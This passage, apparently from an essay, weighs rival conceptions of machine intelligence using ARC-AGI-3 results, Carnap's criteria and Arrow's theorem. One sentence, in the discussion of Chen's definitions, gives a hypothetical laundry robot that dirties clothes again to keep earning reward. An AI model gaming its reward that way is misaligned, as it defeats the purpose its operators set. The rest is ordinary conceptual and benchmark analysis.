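with the ratio capped at 1.15. The human figure is roughly the median among those who completed the level on their first attempt. If people need 20 actions and the system needs 40, it scores (20/40)² = 0.25. If it needs 100, it scores 0.04, and at about that point the test stops it to save money. Later levels have more weight, and a system that skips levels can't make up for them with speed on the others. In a game with five levels, one that matches people on the first four and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%.

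Squaring the ratios can change which of two systems has the higher average, though not which did better on a single level. Suppose people need 18 actions on each of two levels that count equally. System A needs 20 and 72, and system B needs 30 and 30. The ratios of human to system actions average 0.58 for A and 0.60 for B, but their squares average 0.44 for A and 0.36 for B. Squaring therefore puts A ahead, although it took 92 actions in total and B took 60. The foundation squares the ratios to penalize very inefficient play more heavily, which is a reasonable preference but not part of Chollet's definition.

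### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Later models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The later scores in the following table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Release listed | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
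| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2, 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| October 13, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 10, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the jump in September came from a change of harness. The gain was still very large in the standard harness, where the best score rose from below 1% to Astra's 62.7% in about six months.

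The top scores can no longer be used to rank the leading systems. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 are 2.3 points apart, but Astra's own scores varied by 3.2 points when ARC Prize ran it in a single harness at different levels of reasoning effort, and its best score did not come from the highest effort. At maximum effort, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, but no game can count for more than 100%, so a system that learns twice as fast as people scores hardly higher than one that only matches them. Top scores stopped separating systems earlier on ARC-AGI-1, where ten of the releases since June that ARC Prize lists are tied at 98.5%.

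The ceiling is a defect of the score, not the conception. The action counts behind the scores have no ceiling and could still show which of two leading models learns games faster. The score also still separates models below the ceiling. In September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%.

Practice could account for some of the progress. A reader commenting on Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay about the July result, predicted that developers would saturate the test by training on many similar games, and objected that success through accumulated experience would defeat the test's purpose. Outsiders can't rule out such training, but results in other formats suggest it isn't the whole explanation. DiG-bench, which appeared in August 2026, consists of text games with hidden rules, made of short strings of symbols. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports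 that Astra, released only weeks after the benchmark, won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort in a basic harness.

A system that scores near 100% also does better than an average person would. The baseline comes only from people who finished a level, and the foundation accepted a game if two of its ten testers could complete it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

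### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5

In July 2026, two tests by the same organization ranked two leading models in opposite orders. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, 92.5% to 90.4%, but trailed it on ARC-AGI-3, 7.8% to 30.2%.

Reasoning effort doesn't explain the reversal. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the "max" setting and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at "high", because there was too little time to run ARC-AGI-3 at both settings. At "high", Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2, so it still trailed Sol there. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol lost to Opus 5 even though it had the higher setting. Its run used maximum effort and cost close to $20,000, according to Alberto.

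The harness explains more of Opus 5's lead. OpenAI reported that Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its private reasoning between moves and summarized old material instead of deleting it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figures are for the public games, which are easier, and the 30.2% is for private ones. If the new settings had multiplied Sol's score on the private games by the same factor of 2.9, it would have reached about 22%. This rough guess suggests that the harness accounted for much of Opus 5's lead, but perhaps not all of it.

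In a reply quoted by The Decoder, Chollet rules out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He acknowledges that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the settings and the cost are reported. Even then, a small lead is hard to attribute to a difference between the models.

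The models' priors may also have differed. APXML's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the end of Sol's training data as February 2026, a month before the release of ARC-AGI-3. For Opus 5, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026, two months after the release. Opus 5 could therefore have learned from public games and discussions of them that appeared too late for Sol. Sol could still have learned from three of the games, which had been public since July 2025, and neither model can have seen the private games on the web. Even so, the widely reported comparison between the two models may not meet the condition of similar priors.

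Opus 5's lead in learning in the July results does not clearly conflict with how the models compare under the task-capability conception, because two composites of task scores rank Opus 5 and Sol in opposite orders, both by small margins. On the Epoch index, Sol scored 161.6, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), and Opus 5 scored 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. On the other composite, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put Opus 5 at 61 and Sol at 59.

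The clearer disagreement was within the skill-efficiency conception. Its supporters designed both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, but ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning from given examples and ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration. Chollet's definition allows for this because it makes intelligence relative to a scope of tasks. So "Opus 5 learns more efficiently than Sol" is incomplete until someone says which tasks, just as "Opus 5 is better at tasks than Sol" is.

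### Whether the learner is the model or its training

Chollet's formal definition separates the system that learns from the program it produces. His example of a learning system is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games. The trained network is a "skill program", and he calls such programs the non-intelligent output of intelligence. If this applies to language models, people who ask whether Astra is smarter than Fable 5.2 should instead compare the processes that OpenAI and Anthropic used to train them. A company that produced an equally good model from half the data would have the more intelligent process, but the models would not differ in intelligence.

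This reading made more sense when a trained network could do little beyond what it had been trained to do. A current model can work out the rules of a new game while playing it, by reasoning and keeping notes, without any change to its parameters. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes models' first measurable ability to adapt to reasoning during the test. The trained model is therefore a learner too, and since it is the thing people use and refer to by name, it is the natural subject of comparisons.

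But if the model is the learner, all its training becomes part of its priors, and Chollet's formula would divide by whatever part of that training was relevant. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the model's actions in the game, not its earlier training, so its score is a good guide to skill-efficiency only to the extent that the games are new to the model.

The harness can also do some of the learning. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model writes its theory of a game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3% in OpenAI's coding harness and 96.7% in Schema, so changing the harness reversed the two models' ranking.

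Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models could already understand new environments and needed the right harness to use that ability. One could equally say that Schema's designers supplied a method of learning that the models did not adopt by themselves. Such help can be narrow. In an example from the ARC Prize Foundation, a harness designed at Duke University around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. If the claim is about the model, a harness that works only on familiar games should not count in the model's favor. Schema is harder to dismiss, because it also helped Astra on DiG-bench and in a large maze.

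### Actions, data, computation and money

Efficiency is always relative to some resource or risk. Chollet chose information, but he lists computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives that others might build into the definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so a system can think for an hour before each move, at any expense, without lowering its score.

Whether AI or people come out as more efficient depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or money. Astra is more efficient in its use of actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it costs far more to run. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before small bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the test set at launch, which is about 27 times what a human tester was paid. The energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth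 of a cent as electricity.

More reasoning before each action can make an AI system cheaper to run, because the system then takes fewer actions. In the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while its run without reasoning cost $49,791 and scored much lower, at 35.2%. More reasoning doesn't always save money, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost so readers can see both.

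A defender of the skill-efficiency conception has a good argument for measuring experience by counting actions. Only acting gives a system new information about the game, so thinking isn't experience under Chollet's definition. But the number of actions is an imperfect measure of information, because one action may reveal a whole rule and another may reveal nothing. The count also includes moves a player makes after it has understood the game, so a system that learns the rules immediately but takes a roundabout route loses points for poor planning.

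The right measure of efficiency depends on which resource is scarce. For a robot near people, or a laboratory where each experiment takes a month, the number of trials a system needs matters most. A company that pays for a model to do its accounts will care more about the price. These measures can rank the same systems differently, so "more efficient" is ambiguous unless the resource is specified.

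### Slow learners that go further

Suppose system A learns a subject quickly but soon stops improving, while system B learns slowly but eventually solves problems that A never will. Under Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison, we may compare them only at a skill level that both reach, so A counts as more intelligent. B has greater potential, which is his term for the maximum skill a system can reach.

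The formula is less decisive, because Chollet gives two versions of it. One uses a sufficient level of skill, and the other uses the highest level each system can reach. Without the terms for value and generalization difficulty, a system's score is its skill divided by the total of its priors and experience. If the sufficient level is 10, and A reaches it with a total of 0.5 while B needs 1.0, A scores 20 and B scores 10. If A's maximum skill is 12 at a total of 0.6, and B's is 60 at a total of 2.0, A still scores 20 but B scores 30. Chollet would reject the second comparison as unfair, since he thinks efficiency can't be meaningfully compared between systems that end up at vastly different levels of skill.

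His defender can say that potential and intelligence are different things, and that we understand A and B better if we use a separate word for each. This is right as advice for research but less convincing as an account of what "smarter" means. Many people would call a slow mathematician who eventually proves a deep theorem smarter than a quick student who never gets beyond the textbook, and they would still say so after hearing how long the proof took.

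The choice of threshold matters even without such extreme cases. If one system becomes competent sooner but the other becomes expert sooner, a low threshold favors the first and a high one the second. If only one of them can reach the threshold, there is no fair comparison, although most people would call the system that reaches it smarter.

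## Can one conception be ranked above the others?

One way to judge a conception of intelligence is by how well it matches what most people would call smarter. This can't be the only standard, because the everyday concept is too loose to settle close cases. Some other standards assume the answer. Judging conceptions by how well they predict success at office work guarantees that task capability ranks first, and judging them by how little practice distorts them guarantees the same for skill efficiency. A fair ranking needs criteria that people would also accept for judging concepts unrelated to intelligence.

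### Carnap's criteria and the two concepts of probability

Carnap set out such criteria in a book on probability. He thought that an explication can't strictly be right or wrong, because the everyday concept it replaces is inexact, but that one explication can be more satisfactory than another. Chen quotes his four criteria:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
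- Exactness: the rules for using the concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the concept helps people to formulate many general statements, which are empirical laws for most concepts and theorems for logical ones.
- Simplicity: the concept is as simple as the other three criteria permit. Carnap used this mainly to choose between concepts that were about equally fruitful.

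The word "fish" shows how one criterion for choosing a concept, similarity to the old one, can give way to another, fruitfulness. "Fish" once covered roughly everything that lives in the sea, including whales, dolphins and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called "piscis", that excludes these mammals. The new concept is more fruitful, and it still works in most cases where people used to say "fish".

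With probability, however, Carnap found that scholars of his day who were criticizing one another's definitions were trying to define two different concepts. One is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, as when a detective says that the butler is probably guilty. The other is relative frequency in the long run, as when an insurer says that a certain type of house has a 1% probability of burning down in a year. Carnap concluded that neither concept could replace the other and that no broader concept covered both, so he kept both and called them probability₁ and probability₂.

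Carnap's criteria can only rank rival explications of the same concept, so the probability example is more relevant here. If "smart" covers two concepts, asking which conception of intelligence is best may be like asking whether degree of confirmation is better than relative frequency. The two concepts would most likely be what a system can already do and how readily it learns to do new things.

### A checklist of desirable properties

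In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter rated eleven tests and definitions of intelligence, including their own, on twelve desirable properties. They asked, for example, whether each test or definition is valid (captures intelligence and not something related to it), covers a wide range of ability, is free of bias toward any culture or species, and is practical to carry out. For each property, they marked it "yes", "debatable", "no" or "unknown".

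The Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, got "no" on eight of the twelve properties. Legg and Hutter's own measure got "no" only on practicality. But a test of how well a system compresses text and the C-Test, which asks for the next item in a sequence, also got only one "no" each, in both cases for not being "dynamic", meaning that they don't directly test the ability to learn and adapt over time. A researcher who needs results soon could reasonably prefer either test to Legg and Hutter's measure, which nobody can compute.

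Legg and Hutter acknowledge that some of their marks are debatable. Their choice of properties is also debatable, because requiring a test to be dynamic assumes that learning is part of intelligence, which a supporter of the task-capability conception might deny. They also did not mark their own measure down for being incompletely defined, although its ranking of agents depends on a reference machine that they left unspecified.

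Someone who accepts the checklist can still prefer another approach. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) reuses Legg and Hutter's factors but argues for psychometrics. It rejects single-task tests as invalid on the ground that general intelligence requires adapting to unforeseen environments, which is again a view about what intelligence is.

### Different winners under the same criteria

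Carnap's criteria are less open to this complaint, but they have not produced agreement either. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) used them to choose a definition that could guide the building of AI systems. It selected Wang's own definition, that intelligence is the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power and must handle new tasks that can arrive at any moment and be about anything.

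Wang's criticism of defining intelligence as problem-solving ability also bears on the task-capability conception, whose supporters have to say which problems require intelligence. If all problems require it, AI is just another name for computing. If only problems that no machine can solve require it, each problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a machine solves it. Wang adds that people don't think it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when this works perfectly.

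The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants to mark the boundary of AI as a field. It is less of a problem for comparative claims, which need a list of tasks and weights but no boundary between problems that require intelligence and problems that don't. The point about trying every possibility is stronger, and Wang also uses it against Legg and Hutter. Wang considers their definition exact and simple, but thinks it does worse on similarity and fruitfulness because their ideal agent has unlimited computing power.

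Wang's own definition is hard to use for comparing two language models. It has no scale, and it counts the attempt to adapt, whatever the result. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted even if the future turns out differently. Wang also sets aside the commercial use of "intelligent" to mean "more powerful" or "better". But companies may mean this when they call a new model smarter, so the definition could be excellent for research and still a poor account of their claims. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, partly because this is closer to how people apply the word "intelligent" to animals and human experts.

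In January 2026, Chen applied the same four criteria to six definitions and rejected any that was seriously deficient on one of them. To judge fruitfulness, Chen asked whether researchers could measure intelligence under the definition at a reasonable cost and whether the results would apply to the real world. Five of the six definitions correspond or come close to one of the four conceptions.

- IQ scores do badly on similarity and fruitfulness. A model may score well because its training data resembled the test, and average human scores have risen faster over the generations than many scholars think intelligence has.
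- Solving complex problems does badly on exactness, since nobody has a precise account of "complex". Chen also imagines a person at the controls of a superhumanly strong and precise robot, who solves more problems than before without becoming more intelligent.
- Maximizing reward does badly on similarity. A laundry robot rewarded for cleaning clothes might dirty them again in order to keep washing.
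- Adapting to many environments is too broad, because some viruses and microscopic animals do it well.
- Learning efficiently clashes with ordinary usage. Children learn more efficiently than adults, so people would become less intelligent as they grew up.

Some of Chen's objections to learning efficiency don't apply to Chollet's version of it. Chen says that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, and that it would rank AI far above people because AI can absorb hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. Chollet's formula gives a system a lower score the more experience it uses, so a model that needed that many examples would score low.

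The sixth definition, the ability to predict, does best of the six. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between two people who both expect rain when only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and benefit from the prediction. Chen admits that this is slightly less simple but considers it better on the other three criteria.

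The case for the definition's exactness is weak. Chen argues that it captures many aspects of human prediction, but this supports its similarity rather than its exactness. "Benefit" also seems no more precise than "complex", and Chen concedes that observers can disagree about whether an action is beneficial. Chen also concludes that we can't yet measure the intelligence of current AI agents because they lack some of the required abilities, including making predictions without an outside trigger. If that is right, we can't use the winning definition to determine which of two current models is smarter.

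### Judging definitions by how well they settle disputes

Another approach is to choose a purpose first and derive the criteria from it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, asks which definitions of AGI would let independent judges settle whether a system has reached it. The framework has five criteria, each scored high, partial or low:

- Test: competent people could agree on whether a system passes.
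- Breadth: the definition requires success in many different domains, fixed before anyone sees the results.
- Autonomy: the definition states whether a system must set its own goals.
- Comparison: the definition specifies the standard to meet, such as the median adult or an expert.
- Stability: the same rule gives comparable results over time.

Aguilera Briones then applies a representative definition from each family to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

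| Family | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | True if the chosen tasks are accepted as broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Not established |
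| Psychometric parity | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not established |
| Skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not established |

A sixth position, that no shared definition of AGI is available or desirable, leads to no verdict. The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, as Aguilera Briones stresses, and some of it is out of date. Skill acquisition did not support the claim because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but the leading models now score above 90% on that test.

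The task-performance conception scores lower than psychometric parity and skill acquisition on every criterion, so no weighting of the criteria could put it first. But these scores are for a loose version, in which the person making the claim picks the tasks and never says which humans are the standard. A version with published tasks, weights and conditions would do much better. The two top families are tied, and Legg and Hutter's measure was not scored.

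Aguilera Briones adds a governance audit, which records who wrote a definition, who gains from the results of applying it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who can revise the definition. These questions matter in agreements like the one OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, under which some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, OpenAI would declare when AGI had arrived, and an independent panel would verify the declaration. The audit has no score, because an author's interest in a definition does not make the definition wrong.

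The framework is suited to settling disputes, and Aguilera Briones says other purposes would need different weights. For example, a definition meant to trigger safety measures early could allow false alarms that would be unacceptable in one used by a judge.

### The four conceptions under Carnap's criteria

None of these authors scored exactly the four conceptions that "smarter" could refer to, so the marks in the following table are new, and a reader could reasonably dispute them. They rate each conception for the purpose of comparing current AI systems. Fruitfulness has two columns because a conception can help predict how well systems will do familiar work without helping much with unfamiliar work.

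| Conception | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness for familiar work | Fruitfulness for unfamiliar work | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychometric | Middling | Strong | Middling | Middling | Middling |
| Task-capability | Middling | Strong | Strong | Middling | Strong |
| Generality | Weak | Strong | Weak | Middling | Strong |
| Skill-efficiency | Middling | Middling | Weak | Strong | Weak |

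Three of the conceptions each match part of ordinary usage. People think of intelligence as an all-round ability, as the psychometric conception implies, but they don't think Ann can become less smart than Bob just because a stranger took the same test. They judge one another by the problems they solve, but give less credit for an answer that took a lot of practice. They admire quick learners, but also the slow mathematician who proves a deep theorem. The generality conception is further from usage because it can give tiny artificial games more weight than programming, law and medicine.

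No conception is exact until someone specifies details such as the sample of models, the list of tasks or the reference machine. The marks for exactness apply to each conception with those details specified. Skill efficiency gets a lower mark because it requires the most choices, including a scope of tasks and a threshold of skill, and because Chollet's two versions of the formula can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

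For familiar work, a system's results on a sample of that work are usually the best guide. A general factor is less useful because it hides specialized strengths. Learning speed is also less useful, since a client gains little from knowing how fast a model learned to do accounts. For unfamiliar work, an efficient learner should have an advantage over a system that needed more practice to reach the same score. Task scores and the general factor also give some guidance there, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Performance in simple artificial games would be evidence of adaptability, though perhaps only to simple environments.

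A list of tasks and a weighted average is easy to understand. The formula for Legg and Hutter's measure fits on one line. The psychometric conception requires a statistical model, and Chollet's definition requires several technical terms, each with its own formula.

These marks are only ordinal, so adding them up would be unjustified, but we can still check whether one conception does at least as well as another in every column. Task capability does at least as well as the psychometric and generality conceptions in every column and better in two, so it ranks above both however the columns are weighted. Its lead over the psychometric conception is fragile, because if a single underlying ability explains the general factor, that factor may be the better guide to unfamiliar work, and the order would then depend on the weights. Its lead over generality is safer for comparing AI systems, but a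 theorist who wants to prove results about ideal agents should probably rank generality higher, since Carnap counted leading to theorems as one way a concept can be fruitful.

Whether task capability ranks above skill efficiency depends on how much weight unfamiliar work gets and on two uncertain marks. The first is skill efficiency's mark for unfamiliar work. The opposite results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on two ARC-AGI tests suggest that efficiency at learning one kind of task may be a poor guide to efficiency at learning another. If this mark is only middling, task capability dominates skill efficiency as well. The second uncertain mark is task capability's mark for similarity, which would be lower for someone who thinks heavily practiced performance isn't intelligence at all.

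### Why authors' criteria favor their own definitions

Legg and Hutter, Wang, and Chen each found that their own definition did best or nearly best. *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020) describes Wang's article as an argument both for a definition and for an associated research project, a reasoning system called NARS. The criteria were therefore unlikely to favor a definition that made the project pointless.

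A definition's high score on its author's own criteria isn't good evidence of bias by itself, because even an honest author would choose a definition with the properties they value. Some authors also report unfavorable results for their own definitions, as Legg and Hutter did on practicality and Chen did on simplicity. Wang acknowledges that researchers weight the criteria "subjectively" because they value them differently.

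The pattern is a problem when a criterion restates the favored definition, because other definitions then score badly just for being different. It is also a problem when an author criticizes a fault in other definitions but excuses it in their own, as Chen seems to do with vague terms. And it misleads readers when an author chooses criteria for one purpose and then presents the winner as the best definition for everyone. A useful check is whether supporters of the other definitions would have accepted the criteria before seeing the scores.

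Authors can legitimately define intelligence for different purposes if they state those purposes. Wang wants to know what to build, Aguilera Briones wants to settle public disputes, and a customer wants to know which model to pay for. They can disagree about the best definition without any of them being wrong. Aguilera Briones also discloses a professional interest in the framework's success and says that nobody else has yet tested whether independent raters would give the same scores.

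### The case for putting task capability first

The best argument for ranking task capability above the other conceptions has four premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. People compare AI systems mainly to make decisions, such as which one to buy or which to trust with a job. This is true of customers, but a scientist may want to know how intelligence works, and a government may want to know what AI will be able to do in five years.
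2. These decisions depend on what a system can do, however it learned to do it. The objection is that how a system learned is evidence about what it will do in situations that nobody has tested.
3. People who disagree need a claim that they can check, and they can run the same tasks on both systems. But a claim can be true even when it is hard to check, and researchers can also calculate general factor scores from public results.
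4. People can choose the tasks fairly. An independent body could fix the tasks before seeing any results, which would prevent a company from picking the ones it wins. It would still have to decide how much programming counts against mathematics, and reasonable people disagree about that.

For someone choosing a system for known work, the objections are weak and the argument for putting task capability first succeeds. Even then, it doesn't determine a particular ordering of models, so two people who both put task capability first could still disagree about which model was smarter.

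### The case for putting skill efficiency first

The rival argument starts from the premise that intelligence should be something other than skill. We already have words such as "capable" and "skilled" for a system that does its tasks well, and using "smart" for the same thing would lose a useful distinction. This is a good reason for researchers to keep the terms apart, but a weaker reason to think that other people do. A company that calls its model smarter often supports the claim by listing things the model can do.

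A second premise is Chollet's point that developers can increase a model's skill at a task by adding training data. But developers also train models to reason and to explore unfamiliar games. If an ability doesn't count as intelligence because it was trained, a model's ability to learn may not count either. A defender can answer that an ability to learn is useful in more situations than a single practiced skill. That is plausible, but it makes breadth the reason for valuing the ability, rather than the absence of training.

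The argument also assumes that future work will be unfamiliar enough for efficient learners to do better at it. That assumption is most convincing for scientific research and emergencies, and least convincing for routine work, where a company can train a slow learner once and use it for years.

Finally, we must be able to tell which system learns more efficiently. The best models now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and outsiders don't know what they were trained on. New tests could separate the models again, but only developers can reveal the training data. Until then, this conception may be the right one for people who care about unfamiliar work but give them little help in ranking the leading models.

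Someone persuaded by both arguments can keep both concepts, as Carnap did with probability, and perhaps call one system "more capable" and the other "quicker to learn". Carnap kept both partly because he thought no broader concept covered the two kinds of probability. Nobody has shown this for intelligence, though Wang doubts that the rival definitions can be combined like the reports of the blind men in the parable, who each describe a different part of one elephant. Wang prefers to compare the definitions to the views in a Chinese poem about Mount Lu, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another.

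## Can the conceptions be combined into one ordering?

Different conceptions of intelligence sometimes rank two AI systems in opposite orders. Reporting each ranking separately avoids the problem but leaves open which system is smarter overall. Combining the rankings into one requires an aggregation rule. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy every condition on a short list, though each condition looks reasonable.

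Arrow's theorem is about combining many people's preferences into one social ranking. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply it to adjectives such as "healthier" by treating dimensions as voters and objects as candidates. For "smarter", we can treat each conception of intelligence as a voter and each AI system as a candidate.

### Arrow's conditions

The version for adjectives has six conditions. Applied to "smarter", they are:

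- Order only: the rule uses only the order of the systems on each conception. It ignores the size of each lead, and never compares a lead on one conception with a lead on another.
- Full ranking: the overall order is transitive and complete.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every logically possible combination of scores.
- Weak Pareto: a system that leads another on every conception also leads it overall.
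- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B depends only on how A and B score, whatever other systems exist.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single conception whose leader in every pair is always the leader overall.

No rule satisfies all six conditions when there are finitely many conceptions and finitely many systems, with at least three systems. If all six conditions applied to "smarter", we could call one system smarter than another in some respect but never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most adjectives with several dimensions, because people use them without apparent trouble, so they conclude that at least one condition must fail.

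### Four systems and five rules

Suppose systems A, B and C have the following scores on three of the conceptions, and a fourth system, D, comes out later.

| System | Psychometric | Task capability | Skill efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Majority comparison ranks one system above another if it leads on more conceptions. With three systems and three conceptions, A can lead B on two conceptions, B can lead C on two, and C can lead A on two. The resulting ranking is circular, so no system comes first, even though each conception alone ranks all three. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785.

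A weighted sum always gives an order, but the order depends on the weights. With weights of 0.5 for the psychometric conception, 0.3 for task capability and 0.2 for skill efficiency, A gets 6.6, B 6.3 and C 5.1. Swapping the first two weights gives B 6.9, C 5.7 and A 5.4, so A falls from first to last. In general, A is ahead of B exactly when task capability has less than a third of the total weight.

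A weighted sum also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so stretching one scale can change which system comes first overall, even though the systems stay in the same order on that scale.

The Borda count uses only the order of the systems on each conception. A system gets one point for every system it beats on each conception, so A, B and C start with three points each. Suppose a fourth system, D, is added, and A beats it on all three conceptions. Any rule that respects weak Pareto then puts A ahead of D, so D is irrelevant to anyone looking for the smartest system. Yet adding D breaks the three-way tie, because A now has six points, C five and B four.

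| Rule | Order of A, B and C | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison | A circle | Full ranking |
| Leading on every conception | None of them ranked | Full ranking |
| Weighted sum (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | A, B, C | Order only |
| Borda count | A tie, then A, C, B once D arrives | Independence |
| Task capability alone | B, C, A | Non-dictatorship |

Adding a weak model can reorder the others on real leaderboards in the same way. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 language models on high school world history by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

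The rule used to combine scores can change the ranking. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied voting rules to GLUE, a benchmark that combines nine language datasets. The same AI system came first under each of the five rules compared with the usual average, but the human baseline rose by up to 13 places in a list of 30. On the harder SuperGLUE, three of the five rules produced a different winner from the average.

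### Accepting circles or gaps

One way out is to stop requiring a full ranking. We could then use majority comparison, although it can produce circles. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that a few philosophers accept circles for "better than", but most think comparatives can't run in circles. If A is smarter than B and B is smarter than C, it is hard to understand a further claim that C is smarter than A.

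Gaps in the ordering are easier to accept. The Strong Pareto Rule ranks systems by dominance alone, so in the example it puts A ahead of D and leaves every other pair unranked. Supporters of all three conceptions would accept every ranking it gives, but leading models tend to have mixed records, so it would leave many of the comparisons that people argue over unranked.

Treating unranked pairs as ties doesn't help. A would tie with B because each is ahead of the other on at least one conception, and B would tie with D for the same reason, yet A would still be ahead of D. "Equally smart" would no longer be transitive, and we could infer almost nothing from a tie about how the two systems compare with a third.

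Majority comparison and the Strong Pareto Rule are each provably the only rule that satisfies a particular list of conditions. Both lists require the rule to treat all dimensions alike. In an election, this requirement is a matter of fairness to voters, but fairness gives us no reason to count every dimension of an adjective equally, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden reject the requirement. Someone who thinks learning speed matters more to intelligence than a general factor does can then give learning speed more weight.

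The linguist Galit Sassoon proposes, in an account that D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss, that "intelligent" applies to a person who reaches a threshold on enough dimensions. She tentatively extends this to comparisons, so that whoever reaches the threshold on more dimensions is more intelligent. With a threshold of 4, all four systems in the example, including A and D, reach it on two conceptions and count as equally intelligent. This violates weak Pareto, the condition that D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider hardest to give up.

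Giving up non-dictatorship means that one conception determines the ordering, with the others perhaps breaking ties. This is coherent, but we would again have to choose among the conceptions instead of combining them.

### Comparing leads on different scales

Another way to avoid the problem is to let the rule use the size of each lead, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden find one of the most attractive options. A weighted sum is legitimate if every dimension has an interval scale and we can compare a gap on one dimension with a gap on another. We would have to say, for example, how large a lead on the general factor matches a halving of the actions needed to learn a game, and we can't determine that from any benchmark result.

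Multiplying the scores avoids comparing gaps on one dimension with gaps on another, because changing one dimension's units multiplies every system's result by the same amount, so the order stays the same. But this requires ratio scales with no negative values. General factor scores don't qualify, because many models score below zero.

The conceptions may not share a type of scale. A composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index arguably gives only an order. A general factor score calibrated on a fixed sample might have an interval scale, and Chollet's formula, which divides skill by what was needed to acquire it, seems to have a ratio scale. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) study how to combine scales of different types. We could treat every scale as ordinal, but this would discard information. We could instead turn the orders into numbers,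 for example with Borda points, but these numbers would be arbitrary.

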